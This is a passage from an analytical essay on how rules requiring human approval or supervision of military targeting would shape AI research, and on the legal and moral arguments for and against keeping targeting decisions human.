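Both regimes require data on human decisions, and such data are scarcer than labelled pictures. Madras and colleagues used partly synthetic data because real decisions were hard to obtain and evaluate. An approval rule would increase the need for them, because the laboratory would want to know how analysts judge the same kind of vehicle with a close-up, with a heat map and with neither.

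People are harder to study here than software. Montreuil and colleagues can run a fixed expert on the same example with each source of advice, but an analyst who has seen the close-up cannot then judge the vehicle as if it had never appeared. The laboratory would have to divide the displays among analysts and would see only some of the outcomes. Montreuil and colleagues also studied training on partial outcomes and found that it beat training on all of them at most matched budgets for acquiring advice. Their results come from a fact-checking benchmark and one other dataset, neither of which involves targeting.

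Tests would also have to include people. A laboratory can test a classifier overnight on stored video, but measuring d requires trained operators, realistic time pressure and false matches planted among the real ones. The U.S. Senate's Coons-Reed bill would similarly require a demonstration, before a system is fielded, that its interfaces and training allow people to exercise judgement.

The ResQu paper offers another measure. It describes an engagement by the automation's classification, the person's action and the outcome, and estimates how much the person contributed from how strongly these variables depend on one another. If an operator approves everything that the classifier flags, anyone who knows the classification can predict the action, and the person has contributed almost nothing. The measure could therefore reveal when human approval is only a formality. But an operator who rejects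 matches at random also makes the action harder to predict, so a laboratory would need to measure accuracy as well.

### Research that would gain

If an operator had to approve each target, the display would need to help them check the software's classification. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) gives the example of a whaling ship seen from a submarine. Software detects vessels in a periscope scan and classifies them as military or civilian. It gives the whaler a score of 28 per cent for "training ship", which the paper treats as a rather civilian class, and 20 per cent for "patrol boat", a military one. Neither score is high enough for a clear decision, so the operator has to look. A heat map of the image shows that the ship's harpoon raised the military score, and the operator can discount it.

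Both regimes would send this case to a person, because the model is visibly unsure. They differ when the harpoon leads the model to report a patrol boat with 95 per cent confidence. A machine that refers only doubtful cases would decide this one without a person, while an approval rule would send it to an operator, who would have to overrule a confident but mistaken score. Research on calibrated confidence, meaning scores that match the actual frequency of correct answers, would help under either regime. Under an approval rule, researchers would also have to study how people interpret the scores, for instance whether they read 28 against 20 per cent as doubt or as a narrow win.

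Research on explanation would probably gain too, though not because of this rule alone. *Algorithmic fog of war* argues that existing law calls for models that people can interpret, because commanders and reviewers must foresee what a weapon will do. It concludes that fully opaque systems could violate the laws of war. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, would prioritise performance in real conditions over interpretability, which they regard as poorly standardised for complex models. Under an approval rule, heat maps deserve funding only if they raise the share of errors that people catch. A plausible heat map could lower that share by making a wrong answer look well founded. The whaling ship is a single example and does not show how often operators benefit.

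The case for communications research is clearer. With r fixed at 1, reducing c is the other way to improve the result, and much of c comes from the link. A drone would have to send enough of a scene for a person to judge it and receive the answer before the vehicle moved. It would also need a safe way to hold if no answer came. Researchers would have reason to work on jam-resistant radio and on choosing which parts of an image to send first. They would also have reason to work on logging, because a laboratory cannot estimate d without records of what the operator saw, how long the decision took and what was actually there.

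Warnings matter most under the middle form of the requirement, in which a person supervises and can stop an attack. The ResQu paper describes this kind of control as letting an attack go ahead unless the person aborts it. If the person had to approve the attack first, a distracted or overloaded operator would cause a missed target rather than an attack. A law that required only supervision would therefore make it more important to have alarms that detect something unusual, such as a vehicle outside the training data, early enough for someone to intervene.

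### Research that would lose

An approval rule would most directly restrict weapons that find and attack targets without a communications link, for instance underwater or under jamming. If such a weapon found a new target while out of contact, it would have to hold fire or return to where it could request approval. Research on attacking new targets without a link would lose its purpose, but a drone could still fly, search and record out of contact and report what it found later, so research on those abilities would remain useful.

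Some work on deferral would also no longer be useful for attacks. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) studies how a system can balance its prediction errors against the number of times it asks a person for help. A system that must ask about every proposed attack can't make that trade-off. The method might still help to decide which discarded vehicles deserve a second look.

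It is less certain that an approval rule would reduce research on weapons that learn during use. One reason to let a weapon learn in the field is that it might meet new camouflage when nobody can retrain it, and this reason is weaker if a person must approve its attacks anyway. Operators would also find it harder to learn the typical mistakes of a model that changed from day to day. But an approval rule would give researchers a human judgement on every proposed attack, which they could use to retrain the model between missions. The Coons-Reed bill would require tests of whether developers can rapidly reprogram a system's algorithms on new data. Research might therefore move from weapons that learn by themselves to faster retraining under supervision. The ICRC's legal objection to learning during an attack applies with or without an approval rule.

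Machine assessment of proportionality would lose its most ambitious use, deciding whether an attack goes ahead, but much of the underlying work could continue with the machine advising a person. *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations* (2025) tries out a model of human-machine teamwork for this assessment. The person and the software explain their reasoning to each other, and the joint decision takes account of how confident each is. An officer weighing an attack can use a program's estimate of how many people are in a building, along with considerations that the program leaves out.

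### Research that would continue anyway

Work on the recognition model would continue under either rule, since decision support systems need it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon announced new AI-enabled tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer promised to keep human judgement at the centre of every targeting decision. A laboratory that supplied such tools would still work on improving its recognition model's performance in snow, in fog and among decoys.

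Autonomous navigation needs much of the same research as autonomous targeting. *Algorithmic fog of war* points out that the same perception software may help a vehicle both move and recognize targets. To drive across rough ground without signs or road markings, a vehicle must interpret cluttered scenes, without help when its communications link is down. Some of the progress that autonomous targeting needs would therefore come from navigation projects, which a rule on targeting would not cover.

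Research on fast decisions without human approval would continue for defence against missiles and drones, because most of the proposed American rules make exceptions for such defence. Current policy also favours this work. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 to speed up counter-drone weapons. Under the order, lawyers should complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the information they need, and the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. It is uncertain how much of the research would carry over to ground targets, because training a model to recognise small drones against the sky does not teach it to tell an army lorry from a civilian one.

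### From law to laboratory

A rule on attacks would reach the vehicle project through several intermediaries, who might weaken or strengthen it. Funding is the most obvious channel. In the United States, the department is building institutions around autonomy. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that Hegseth ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials are trying to define the proposed command more clearly. We can only guess how these steps would affect a laboratory's budget under an approval rule. Programme managers would have less reason to fund autonomous attack on vehicles and more reason to fund displays and links, but they might keep funding autonomy as a hedge in case Congress changed the law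 or granted an exception.

Procurement specifications turn doctrine into engineering tasks. The revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026, which Bloomberg reviewed for an article carried by NDTV, envisages a move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them "with human monitoring". It also says that future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A supplier preparing for this would work on human supervision and onboard decision-making. An approval rule would instead give the supplier reason to build systems that wait for a person's approval before acting. The Pentagon says that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, so the doctrine describes an aim rather than present practice.

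A new law can change what a contract requires even if nobody rewrites the contract. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed the department to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association. If Congress prohibited attacks without human approval, those attacks would no longer be lawful uses, so the clause would not require suppliers to support them. This is an inference from the clause's wording rather than from any reported case, and exceptions in the statute would narrow the effect.

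The record of the American directive is mixed on whether review requirements discourage research. When the Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, the policy official Michael Horowitz said that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A month later, the same outlet reported that the revision had turned an obscure review into a procedure developers could follow, with a flowchart and a working group to help them, and quoted advocates and experts who saw it as more helpful than restrictive. According to DefenseScoop (2023), the working group acts as a clearing house for developers who want to know whether their system needs review. A clear review process can thus encourage work that a vague one would deter. Human Rights Watch (2023) acknowledged that the revision had added design constraints and review requirements, but objected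 that some waivers and ambiguous terms remained.

The vehicle project's team might not know at the outset which rules will apply, because the definitions are unsettled. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes continuing disagreement over what "autonomous weapons" means, and *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) states that there is no accepted benchmark for calling a system fully autonomous. Later, the team might not know when a updated model needs another review. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the directive does not define how large a model update must be to need fresh validation, or how often officials should re-evaluate a model that keeps learning. If each retraining might reopen the review, a cautious manager would retrain less often, even when a new model would make fewer mistakes.

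Access to operational data could matter as much as funding. Every approval or rejection would create a record of a human judgement, but armed forces would probably classify many of these records. Laboratories inside defence programmes could then study how operators catch errors, while university groups might have to rely on simulations, as Madras and colleagues did. The records would also be less informative about rejections than approvals. After an approved strike, investigators may be able to identify the targeted vehicle. If the operator rejects a strike, the vehicle drives away, and often nobody learns whether the rejection was right. Laboratories would need follow-up surveillance or staged trials to estimate how often operators wrongly approve or wrongly reject strikes.

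A human decision rule could also affect researchers' willingness to take part in military work, but this effect has the least evidence. The best-documented case involves a company, Anthropic, which in early 2026 rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Arms Control Association describes the Pentagon's response as coercive and unprecedented. A rule requiring human approval might resolve part of such a dispute and attract developers who object only to machines that attack without it. It would do little to attract those who object to surveillance or to any role in choosing targets, since decision support systems also help choose them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues observe that people in the field are often unaware that their work may shape combat, so some never get to choose whether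 to take part. They want universities to protect students from being drawn into classified projects without clear consent.

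## The case that the rule gives up gains in compliance with the laws of war

Under an approval rule, much research would go into helping people catch a machine's mistakes. Some lawyers think this effort could be misdirected, because people make mistakes too, and a good enough machine might comply with the laws of war more often if nobody could interfere with it. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, argues that human control may prove unnecessary for compliance, or even harmful to it. In her view, a blanket requirement for human approval before each attack, or for a way to override the weapon, could rule out a future tool for sparing civilians.

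### How a person could make compliance worse

Hua accepts that a weapon that learns can be hard to predict beforehand and hard to explain afterwards, but she thinks it far from clear that existing law requires any minimum of human control. She is responding to critics who infer from these difficulties that nobody can meaningfully control such a weapon and that it is therefore unlawful.

Hua focuses most on the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which comes from Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions and underlies the more specific precautions. The law does not define constant care. In 2000 a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal wrote that the duty to do everything feasible is "high but not absolute". Hua argues that meaningful human control does not settle what constant care requires, because it is not part of existing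 law and has no agreed definition. She treats it as a guide to designing weapons that comply with the law, so she gives it no weight where it does not help compliance. She would judge any form of human control by whether it helps to spare civilians, which is the purpose of the duty.

The rule might give up gains in compliance partly because of the volume of data people must handle. Targeting staff pass information between the people who plan a campaign and those who fight each engagement, and every step adds delay. The intelligence can also overwhelm analysts. A learning system could revise its plans continuously from sensor data, and Hua thinks it might eventually estimate civilian harm more accurately than people do. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes want a human legal judgement on each attack because they fear that decisions made far from the battlefield rest on a poor picture of it. Hua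 replies that the machine may have a better picture than people do.

A supervisor also adds little protection if they cannot follow the machine's reasoning in the seconds available. If a weapon follows fixed if-then rules, a supervisor may notice something irregular and stop it in time, but a deep neural network may give no such warning. The Pentagon has funded research on software that explains its own outputs, but Hua objects that the explanations leave things out and take time to produce and read.

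Hua also argues that a machine's best decision may look wrong to people. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, found strong moves outside conventional human strategy. In Hua's example, a learning weapon plans to strike target X, which will cause ten civilian casualties. A supervisor thinks the situation fits a familiar pattern, overrides the weapon and attacks target Y, which seems more obviously lawful. If the strike on Y causes more casualties, the override has defeated the purpose of the duty, and Hua concludes that the law would require the weapon to be insulated from its supervisor. (The printed text gives Y fewer than ten casualties, presumably by mistake, since that would prove the supervisor right.) She calls such interference "reverse automation bias", since ordinary automation bias leads people to accept a machine's recommendation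 when they should question it.

The example shows that an override can do harm, but not that it usually would. For that, the sound decisions that supervisors spoil would have to matter more than the bad ones they stop. The supervisor in the example can also choose a different target. One who could only stop the weapon would have spared all ten civilians but left X in action. The comparison with Go also favors the machine, because every game of Go ends in a win or a loss that the program can learn from. It is a separate question whether anyone can write the laws of war as such a score.

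### Control as predictability

Hua replaces human involvement as the test of lawfulness with a test that Alan Schuller, a military lawyer, set out in a 2017 article. Under this test, a weapon may be used if people can reasonably predict that it will comply with the laws of war, and nobody then has to be involved again before it attacks. Schuller (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a summary of his talk to an ICRC expert meeting, explains that only the functions that bear on compliance have to be predictable. A weapon could learn unexpected ways of saving fuel, for instance, if this did not affect what it attacked. He thinks that a lower standard would encourage armed forces to blame computers for violations, and that a higher one would be unreasonable because the software is complex and battle is confusing.

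Schuller calls the decision to kill a human burden and does not want to hand it to a machine. He rejects what he terms functional delegation, which means giving a machine so many functions, or such a combination of them, that nobody can reasonably predict that it will comply with the laws of war. But he thinks a person can carry the burden in advance, for example through careful programming. His argument therefore counts against rules that require human approval or supervision, but hardly at all against the loosest human decision requirement, which demands only limits set in advance.

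Peter Margulies, a legal scholar whose work Hua also discusses, stays closer to supervision. His standard of "dynamic diligence" requires that a weapon trigger human review in riskier settings, such as cities with civilians in them, and that people be able to override it at any time. The review requirement resembles learning to defer, with the danger to civilians helping to determine which cases go to a person. Margulies would not oblige anyone to intervene if the weapon could do the job as well or better, because anger, fear and faulty reasoning also cause targeting errors. He says it is an empirical question whether human input protects civilians or adds to their risk. Hua agrees, but she argues that if intervention can make things worse, the best results may sometimes require a weapon that nobody can override, which would conflict with Margulies's standard.

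She also thinks Schuller's test is incomplete. It covers uncertainty about how a weapon will interact with the battlefield but leaves out the operator, who may trust a failing machine or interrupt one that is working properly. She wants developers to test each weapon with different operators in every scenario. This testing would be equally useful under an approval rule.

Her larger change is to require "optimal predictability" as well as reasonable predictability. Let p(a) be the probability that a course of action a complies with the laws of war, and let p₀ be the lowest probability that counts as reasonable. Schuller's test allows any action for which p(a) ≥ p₀. Hua's standard requires the feasible action with the highest p(a), which must be at least p₀. If three ways of destroying a rocket launcher had probabilities of 0.95, 0.97 and 0.99, and p₀ were 0.95, Schuller's test would allow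 all three, while Hua's standard would require the third.

Hua derives this from military necessity, the principle that an attacker may do only the harm needed to weaken the enemy. Two rules in Article 57 apply this principle. Attackers must choose means and methods that keep incidental harm to civilians as low as feasible, and if several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A soldier under fire cannot compare every option, so the law does not expect it. But many learning systems already rank actions by how well they serve a goal, and Hua argues that adding compliance to the ranking would take little extra effort and would make more of the existing duty feasible.

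This reasoning supports a high standard for weapons better than it supports removing people from the decision. If a person's approval raised p(a), optimal predictability would require approval wherever it was feasible. Hua's conclusion allows for this, since she writes that learning weapons may comply as well or better without human control, or may need it, and that the question requires case-by-case analysis. She objects to a rule that decides it for every weapon in advance.

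She also moves between maximising the chance of compliance and minimising civilian harm, two goals that can conflict. Suppose one strike would certainly hit a launcher but would also kill two bystanders, which is lawful if the launcher is important enough. Another would hit a vehicle on an empty road, with a 5 per cent chance that the vehicle is a civilian lorry carrying only its driver. The first strike is more likely to be lawful, but the second puts far fewer civilian lives at risk. If the two targets offered a similar military advantage, a designer would have to decide which goal the weapon should serve.

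### Fear, anger and the need to shoot first

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued from the failings of soldiers that machines could eventually comply with the laws of war better than people do, though not perfectly. When a car approaches a checkpoint fast, it may carry a bomb or a frightened family, and a soldier who waits to find out could be killed. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until the driver's intentions are clear, and if it waits too long, the army loses a machine. It also feels no fear, and no anger at the death of a comrade. Arkin hoped, too, that it would avoid fitting new information to what it already expects, as people under stress tend to do. Schieman, who writes about moral responsibility for such weapons, treats whether machines might judge better than people as a serious empirical question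 for policy.

Arkin proposed a software component called an ethical governor, named after the device that limits a steam engine's speed. It sits between the weapon and the part of the system that proposes attacks. It blocks any attack that violates prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, or that the mission does not require. If an attack passes both checks, the governor looks for a choice of weapon and aim that keeps expected civilian harm low enough relative to the value of the target.

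The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman made a moral version of the argument in 2013. They thought it mattered how reliably an attacker met a given standard of conduct, not whether the attacker was a person or a machine. On this view, if a weapon were ever built that distinguished civilians from combatants better than the alternatives, a ban would endanger civilians by keeping it out of use.

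How much of this an approval rule would give up depends on where the person sits. An operator who approves a robot's shots from a distant base is in no danger either and can wait. Arkin's point about self-preservation therefore supports taking people out of the line of fire, which a remotely operated weapon also does. Anger, fatigue and fixed expectations can still affect a distant operator, so that part of his argument still applies. The governor is compatible with human approval because it works by withholding fire. A weapon could have both and attack only when the software permitted it and the person approved.

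### The duty to use the less harmful weapon

Supporters of this position also claim that existing law supports them. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, reads Article 57 as requiring that an analysis be completed before an attack, but not that a human complete it. He expects that weapons may one day do the analysis at least as well as people. Heller (2023) likewise challenges objections that depend on machines not being human. The ICRC disagrees, holding that the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks cannot delegate legal determinations to machine processes.

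Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) make a more practical argument in *Out of the Loop*. Attackers already have to choose the feasible means that will harm civilians least without giving up military advantage, so they may not use an autonomous weapon system if a weapon under human control would cause less harm, would be as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. A ban would therefore add little protection in those cases, and it would reduce protection where the autonomous weapon is the less harmful choice. A commander who is barred from using the autonomous weapon may lawfully use a more harmful one, provided that the expected harm is not excessive. Without the ban, the same attack, with the same harm to civilians, would have been an unlawful failure to take precautions.

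The argument includes little about cases in which an autonomous weapon would harm more civilians than the alternative, but the alternative would be less likely to succeed or would endanger its crew. The existing duty may permit the autonomous weapon in these cases, so a ban would protect civilians but put the military at a disadvantage. Schmitt and Thurnher concede that the duty has "a fair degree of elasticity" because it depends on what is feasible. Greater elasticity makes the duty a weaker substitute for a ban.

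They suggest that an autonomous weapon might cause less harm by carrying non-lethal arms that the available crewed systems lack, by having more precise sensors, or by making better decisions than a person in a dangerous or fast-changing setting. Only the last depends on whether a person or the weapon decides, because an armed force could fit the same sensors and non-lethal arms to a weapon whose attacks a person approves.

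### Defining the forgone gain

What a human decision requirement gives up can be written as a difference:

G = W(person) − W(machine)

W(person) is the number of wrongful attacks under the best system in which a person decides, and W(machine) is the number under the best system in which the machine decides. Both systems must achieve the same military result in the same conditions, because otherwise a weapon that never fired would score well. The forgone gain, G, is positive if the rule harms protected people and negative if it prevents wrongful attacks.

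The best system in which a person decides includes good sensors, decision support and enough training to use them. Arkin's soldier at the checkpoint has none of this. Comparing a machine with an unaided soldier mixes two quantities:

W(unaided) − W(machine) = [W(unaided) − W(person)] + G

The part in square brackets is the improvement that people get from better equipment, which the rule still allows. Suppose that an army wants to destroy 12 launchers on a road full of civilian traffic. With invented figures, crews without software would make 9 wrongful attacks, crews with the best support would make 3, and a machine deciding alone would make 2. The rule would give up the prevention of only 1 wrongful attack, because better support for the crews would prevent 6 of the 7 that the machine would prevent. If crews with better support made only 1 wrongful attack, G would be −1, even though the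 machine would still make 7 fewer than crews without software.

*Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* (2018), a United States working paper for the Geneva talks, lists five ways in which such technologies can reduce risks to civilians. Munitions can destroy or deactivate themselves when they are no longer needed, as some anti-aircraft rounds do before they fall to the ground. Software can search drone video for signs of civilians that analysts would miss. It can also estimate the likely effects of a strike within minutes, instead of the hours or days this once took. Automated targeting can make weapons more accurate. Finally, robots and sensors can reduce the need for troops to return fire at once in self-defence, for instance by scouting ahead of a patrol or locating a hidden gunman from the sound of the shots. The United States repeated the list in *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020),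 a statement to the same talks.

In most of these examples, the technology helps a person who still decides on the attack. The paper's best-known example of automated targeting is the Thanh Hoa bridge in Vietnam, which survived hundreds of American sorties over seven years before a handful of laser-guided bombs destroyed it, but the crews who dropped those bombs had chosen the bridge themselves. The paper also cites a small guided bomb whose accuracy allows a smaller warhead, which reduces the danger to people nearby regardless of who picked the target.

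A few examples come closer to machine selection. The Sensor-Fuzed Weapon releases submunitions that each find a tank or armoured vehicle on their own, whereas older cluster bombs scatter unguided explosives over an area. An approval rule would forbid it unless approving an attack on a tank column counts as approving each hit. Guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells also select their own targets, but most of the proposed American rules exempt them. The paper is therefore good evidence that automation can spare civilians, but only weak evidence that G is positive.

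G also leaves out harm to civilians in lawful attacks. The working paper notes that civilian casualties do not necessarily mean that anyone broke the law, and much of the additional harm that Schmitt and Thurnher fear from a ban would be lawful. Measuring the full harm from a rule would require a second count, of civilians killed and injured in all attacks.

### Where a gain could remain

A person who can only approve or refuse cannot add a wrongful attack to those the machine proposes. The rule can therefore give up gains in compliance only through its effect on the rest of the operation. Suppose the machine alone would destroy 12 launchers and wrongly hit 2 other vehicles. A person checking the same 14 proposals rejects one of the two false matches but also, by mistake, three of the launchers. The weapon then destroys 9 launchers and makes 1 wrongful attack. To match the machine's military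 result, the army has to destroy the other three launchers by other means, perhaps artillery. If two of those strikes caused excessive civilian harm, there would be 3 wrongful attacks in total, compared with the machine's 2. If the commander instead left the three launchers alone, the rule would have prevented one wrongful attack, and the army would have destroyed three fewer launchers.

Losing the communications link creates the same choice on a larger scale. Schmitt and Thurnher mention the threats of jamming and cyber-attack. If either forced a weapon to hold fire because it could not get approval, the effect on civilians would depend on what the commander did next. Sending a crewed aircraft into strong air defences might bring back the frightened, hurried decisions that Arkin wanted to avoid. Firing less accurate weapons at a launcher's last known position could be worse. If the commander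 waited for the link to return, the loss would be purely military.

Speed matters in a similar way. Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told the ICRC's expert meeting that machines are usually better suited to decisions that must be made within fractions of a second, and that human control of a weapon's effects conflicts with its performance. While an operator studies the picture, a launcher may drive up to a crowded clinic, and the attack may become unlawful. The weapon could still break off after approval if its sensors detected the change, because an approval rule does not stop a machine from cancelling an attack. Delay therefore adds wrongful attacks only if the weapon misses the change, or if the army later attacks the launcher in a place more dangerous to civilians. Delay can also give the launcher time to fire on a town, a harm that G does not count because the defender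 did not carry out that attack.

Removing human error from the final step could improve compliance most when the person does more than approve or refuse an attack. A supervisor who redirects a weapon, as in Hua's example, can cause a wrongful attack that the machine would not have made, and so can a tired operator who has to aim by hand. Setting a looser threshold for matches because people will check them can also add wrongful attacks if those people reject too few of the false matches. The best system in which a person decides would avoid these added attacks, but an army might not field it.

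### Promises about future weapons

An obvious objection is that nobody has built the weapons that would bring this gain. Hua acknowledges that deep learning in targeting only aided human operators when she wrote, and that preparing a system for every eventuality could require impossibly large datasets. Schmitt and Thurnher wrote in 2013 that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage, although the Harpy would count as one under the usual definition. They did not expect machines to assess the military advantage of a strike robustly on their own any time soon, and assumed that people would keep making proportionality decisions.

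Schmitt and Thurnher reply that the critics are speculating as well. Opponents of these weapons predict that no machine will be able to tell soldiers from civilians, which Schmitt and Thurnher say ignores likely technical progress. A ban based on guesses about future weapons could rule out the ones that would harm fewer civilians. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, made the same point in its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), saying that it makes little sense to ban weapons because of what technology can do today. The American government went further in *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), arguing that taking the technology's opportunities can matter as much as avoiding its risks.

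Schmitt and Thurnher also object to holding machines to a higher standard than people. The law requires attackers to act reasonably, and soldiers make mistakes about who is a civilian, yet no one concludes that using soldiers is unlawful. This is a fair answer to critics who reject a weapon because it would sometimes err, but it does not establish whether the machine would err less than a well-equipped person, which a legislator would need to know.

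The prospect of technical progress supports the case against a permanent ban better than it supports any particular estimate of the gain the rule gives up. Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, shows that proponents still describe less harm to civilians and less suffering as benefits autonomous weapons could achieve. Better recognition software would reduce the mistakes of a machine acting alone, but it would also give operators more reliable proposals to check. Progress can therefore lower both W(machine) and W(person), and the difference between them could grow, shrink or change sign.

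## The case for keeping targeting decisions human

Many supporters of a human decision requirement would still want one even if tests showed that a machine deciding alone made fewer wrongful attacks than people with the best support. Some think the laws of war already reserve the decision for people, and others think it wrong to hand over the decision however well the machine performs. Still others expect to get most of the benefit from software that can only hold a weapon back, and some machine-learning researchers fear that their field will lose its openness because of autonomous weapons. These arguments justify different rules, and some do little to justify requiring human approval of each attack.

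### Whether the law already requires a person

The duty to verify a target in Article 57 falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC bases its position on the fact that such duties bind people. In a 2019 paper quoted by Jensen, it holds that distinction, proportionality and precautions require judgements about the particular context, and that the people who plan, decide on and carry out an attack must make them. The ICRC applies this to decision support systems as well as weapons, so the design and use of both must leave combatants able to make these judgements. A commander who uses a program to estimate how many people are in a building still bears the duty.

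If the law already requires a human to make targeting decisions, a legislature can pass a rule to that effect without first estimating the gain it forgoes. The rule takes away nothing that armed forces could lawfully have used. But this holds only for the kind of human decision that the law already requires. The ICRC would accept some weapons that attack without individual approval, provided that a commander has set strict limits and someone supervises. A statute requiring approval of every attack would go further and forfeit any gain from the supervised weapons it excluded.

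Jensen finds no requirement for human judgement in current law and adds that governments disagree too widely for anyone to claim that a prohibition already exists. The United Kingdom, for example, told the Geneva talks in 2019 that human control comes from many safeguards over a weapon's development and use, and that looking only at selection and attack is unlikely to be enough. Later that year, the parties to the convention adopted guiding principles by consensus, which say that human-machine interaction may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. Both camps can accept this wording. Nine states, including Austria, Brazil and Germany, stressed in a joint commentary that the interaction matters for compliance and accountability, while the American commentary left room for fully autonomous weapons.

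Jensen also quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who thinks the law focuses on people for historical reasons and that this could change. He may be right, but that doesn't mean the law has changed. When governments agreed on Article 57 in 1977, hardly anyone expected machines to plan attacks, so the wording may express a principle or may only reflect the lack of an alternative. A person who launches an autonomous weapon has also decided upon an attack, so we can't tell from the wording alone how much that person may leave to the weapon.

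Even some advocates of meaningful human control doubt that the laws of war already require it. Shany and his co-author Yahli Shereshevsky assume for the sake of argument that machines can comply at least as well as people, and concede that it is then hard to call autonomous weapons illegal under existing law. They consider filling the gap with the Martens clause, a treaty provision more than a century old that appeals to "the laws of humanity" where no specific rule applies. But states may ignore a duty derived this way. In 2009 the ICRC argued from general principles that attackers must use the least harmful means even against lawful targets, and important states and commentators rejected the idea. Military lawyers could also use general principles for their own purposes, for example by citing military necessity to justify withholding consent to relief operations. Shany and Shereshevsky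 would therefore prefer a new rule to a creative interpretation of existing ones.

Shany and Shereshevsky find more support in human rights law. In 2019 the Human Rights Committee, a United Nations body on which Shany then sat, stated that the right to life includes a life with dignity. Christof Heyns, a fellow member, had argued that this right requires a person to deliberate before a weapon kills. The Committee also thought that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions under the right to life. The laws of war normally take precedence in battle because they are more specific, but Shany and Shereshevsky reply that the two bodies of law don't conflict here. The laws of war don't address whether leaving the decision to a machine violates dignity, so human rights law could govern that question. Scholars already apply human rights law during armed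 conflict to data protection, which the laws of war barely cover.

The argument is ingenious, but Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge its weaknesses. The Committee raised questions without answering them. It concluded that states should not develop and operate such weapons until they have established that their use would respect the right to life. That conclusion covers development as well as use, but it calls for an assessment that could go either way, much like a weapons review. States have almost never applied human rights law to targeting decisions, and they often dispute whether they owe human rights duties to the people affected by their operations. Shany and Shereshevsky also accept that stronger reasons, including a machine's better compliance with the laws of war, could outweigh any duty of human control. A legislature that relied on this argument would therefore still have to estimate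 the gain it would forgo by keeping targeting decisions human.

### Dignity and the freedom not to shoot

The moral objection to delegation does not depend on any treaty. *The machines must not choose who dies* (2026), a post by an individual author on the ICRC's blog, argues that machines should never pick out and attack people without meaningful human control. The author, whose humanitarian perspective comes from work in the Global South, also expects automated force to fall hardest on the people least able to build or resist it. He cites Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, of May 2026, which warned that delegating decisions on the use of force to machines undermines the basis for justifying any war.

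It is harder to say exactly what the wrong is. Heyns thought that a machine reduces its victim to an object to be destroyed, with no hope of appealing to the enemy's humanity. The philosopher Peter Asaro holds that justice depends on human reason, so people cannot delegate it to an automated process. Shany and Shereshevsky see a difficulty in both views, which Heller has also raised. People program and deploy the weapon, and it is unclear how their decision differs morally from a soldier's decision to fire. One could add that a soldier killed by long-range artillery cannot appeal to anybody either, yet few people conclude that artillery violates human dignity.

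Shany and Shereshevsky base their own answer on the freedom not to shoot. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, once saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The man was a lawful target, but Orwell did not fire, partly because of the trousers. The laws of war permit attacks on enemy soldiers but do not require them, so people sometimes spare a lawful target out of pity or on a whim. A weapon that attacks whatever matches its target profile leaves no chance to spare someone at the last moment. Shany and Shereshevsky think that both attacker and target then lose a part of human dignity, the sense that the outcome is still open. They also fear that, in practice, armies would always use all the force the law allows against every lawful target.

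The practical fear is easier to answer than the moral one. Commanders do not have to send a weapon after every lawful target, and designers could program it to show restraint. Arkin's ethical governor, for example, would also block lawful attacks that the mission did not require. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a machine that imitated human mercy would weaken their case. However, they see few signs that states plan to build one, and its mercy would still be programmed. Heller objects that anyone who counts soldiers' compassion must also count the occasions when they deliberately kill civilians. Shany and Shereshevsky respond by valuing soldiers' freedom to choose rather than their compassion, but that freedom is hard to defend to the civilians who suffer when soldiers choose cruelty.

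If the freedom not to shoot matters most, a person must be able to intervene after the weapon has found its target. This argument supports human approval, or supervision with enough time to act, but gives little support to limits set in advance. It is most persuasive when the target is a person and barely applies to an incoming missile. On this basis, Shany and Shereshevsky treat decision support systems differently from autonomous weapons, because a person who receives a recommendation can still decline to attack, at least if confirming has not become a formality.

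Evidence on error rates cannot settle this dispute. Killing the soldier Orwell spared would not have been a wrongful attack, so sparing him doesn't affect how many wrongful attacks a machine would have prevented. Someone who thinks delegation is wrong in itself can accept that a machine would make fewer mistakes and still refuse to use it. The evidence matters to people who, like Shany and Shereshevsky, would let a dramatic reduction in harm outweigh the objection, but they can't use it to decide how large the reduction would have to be.

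### Who answers for a mistake

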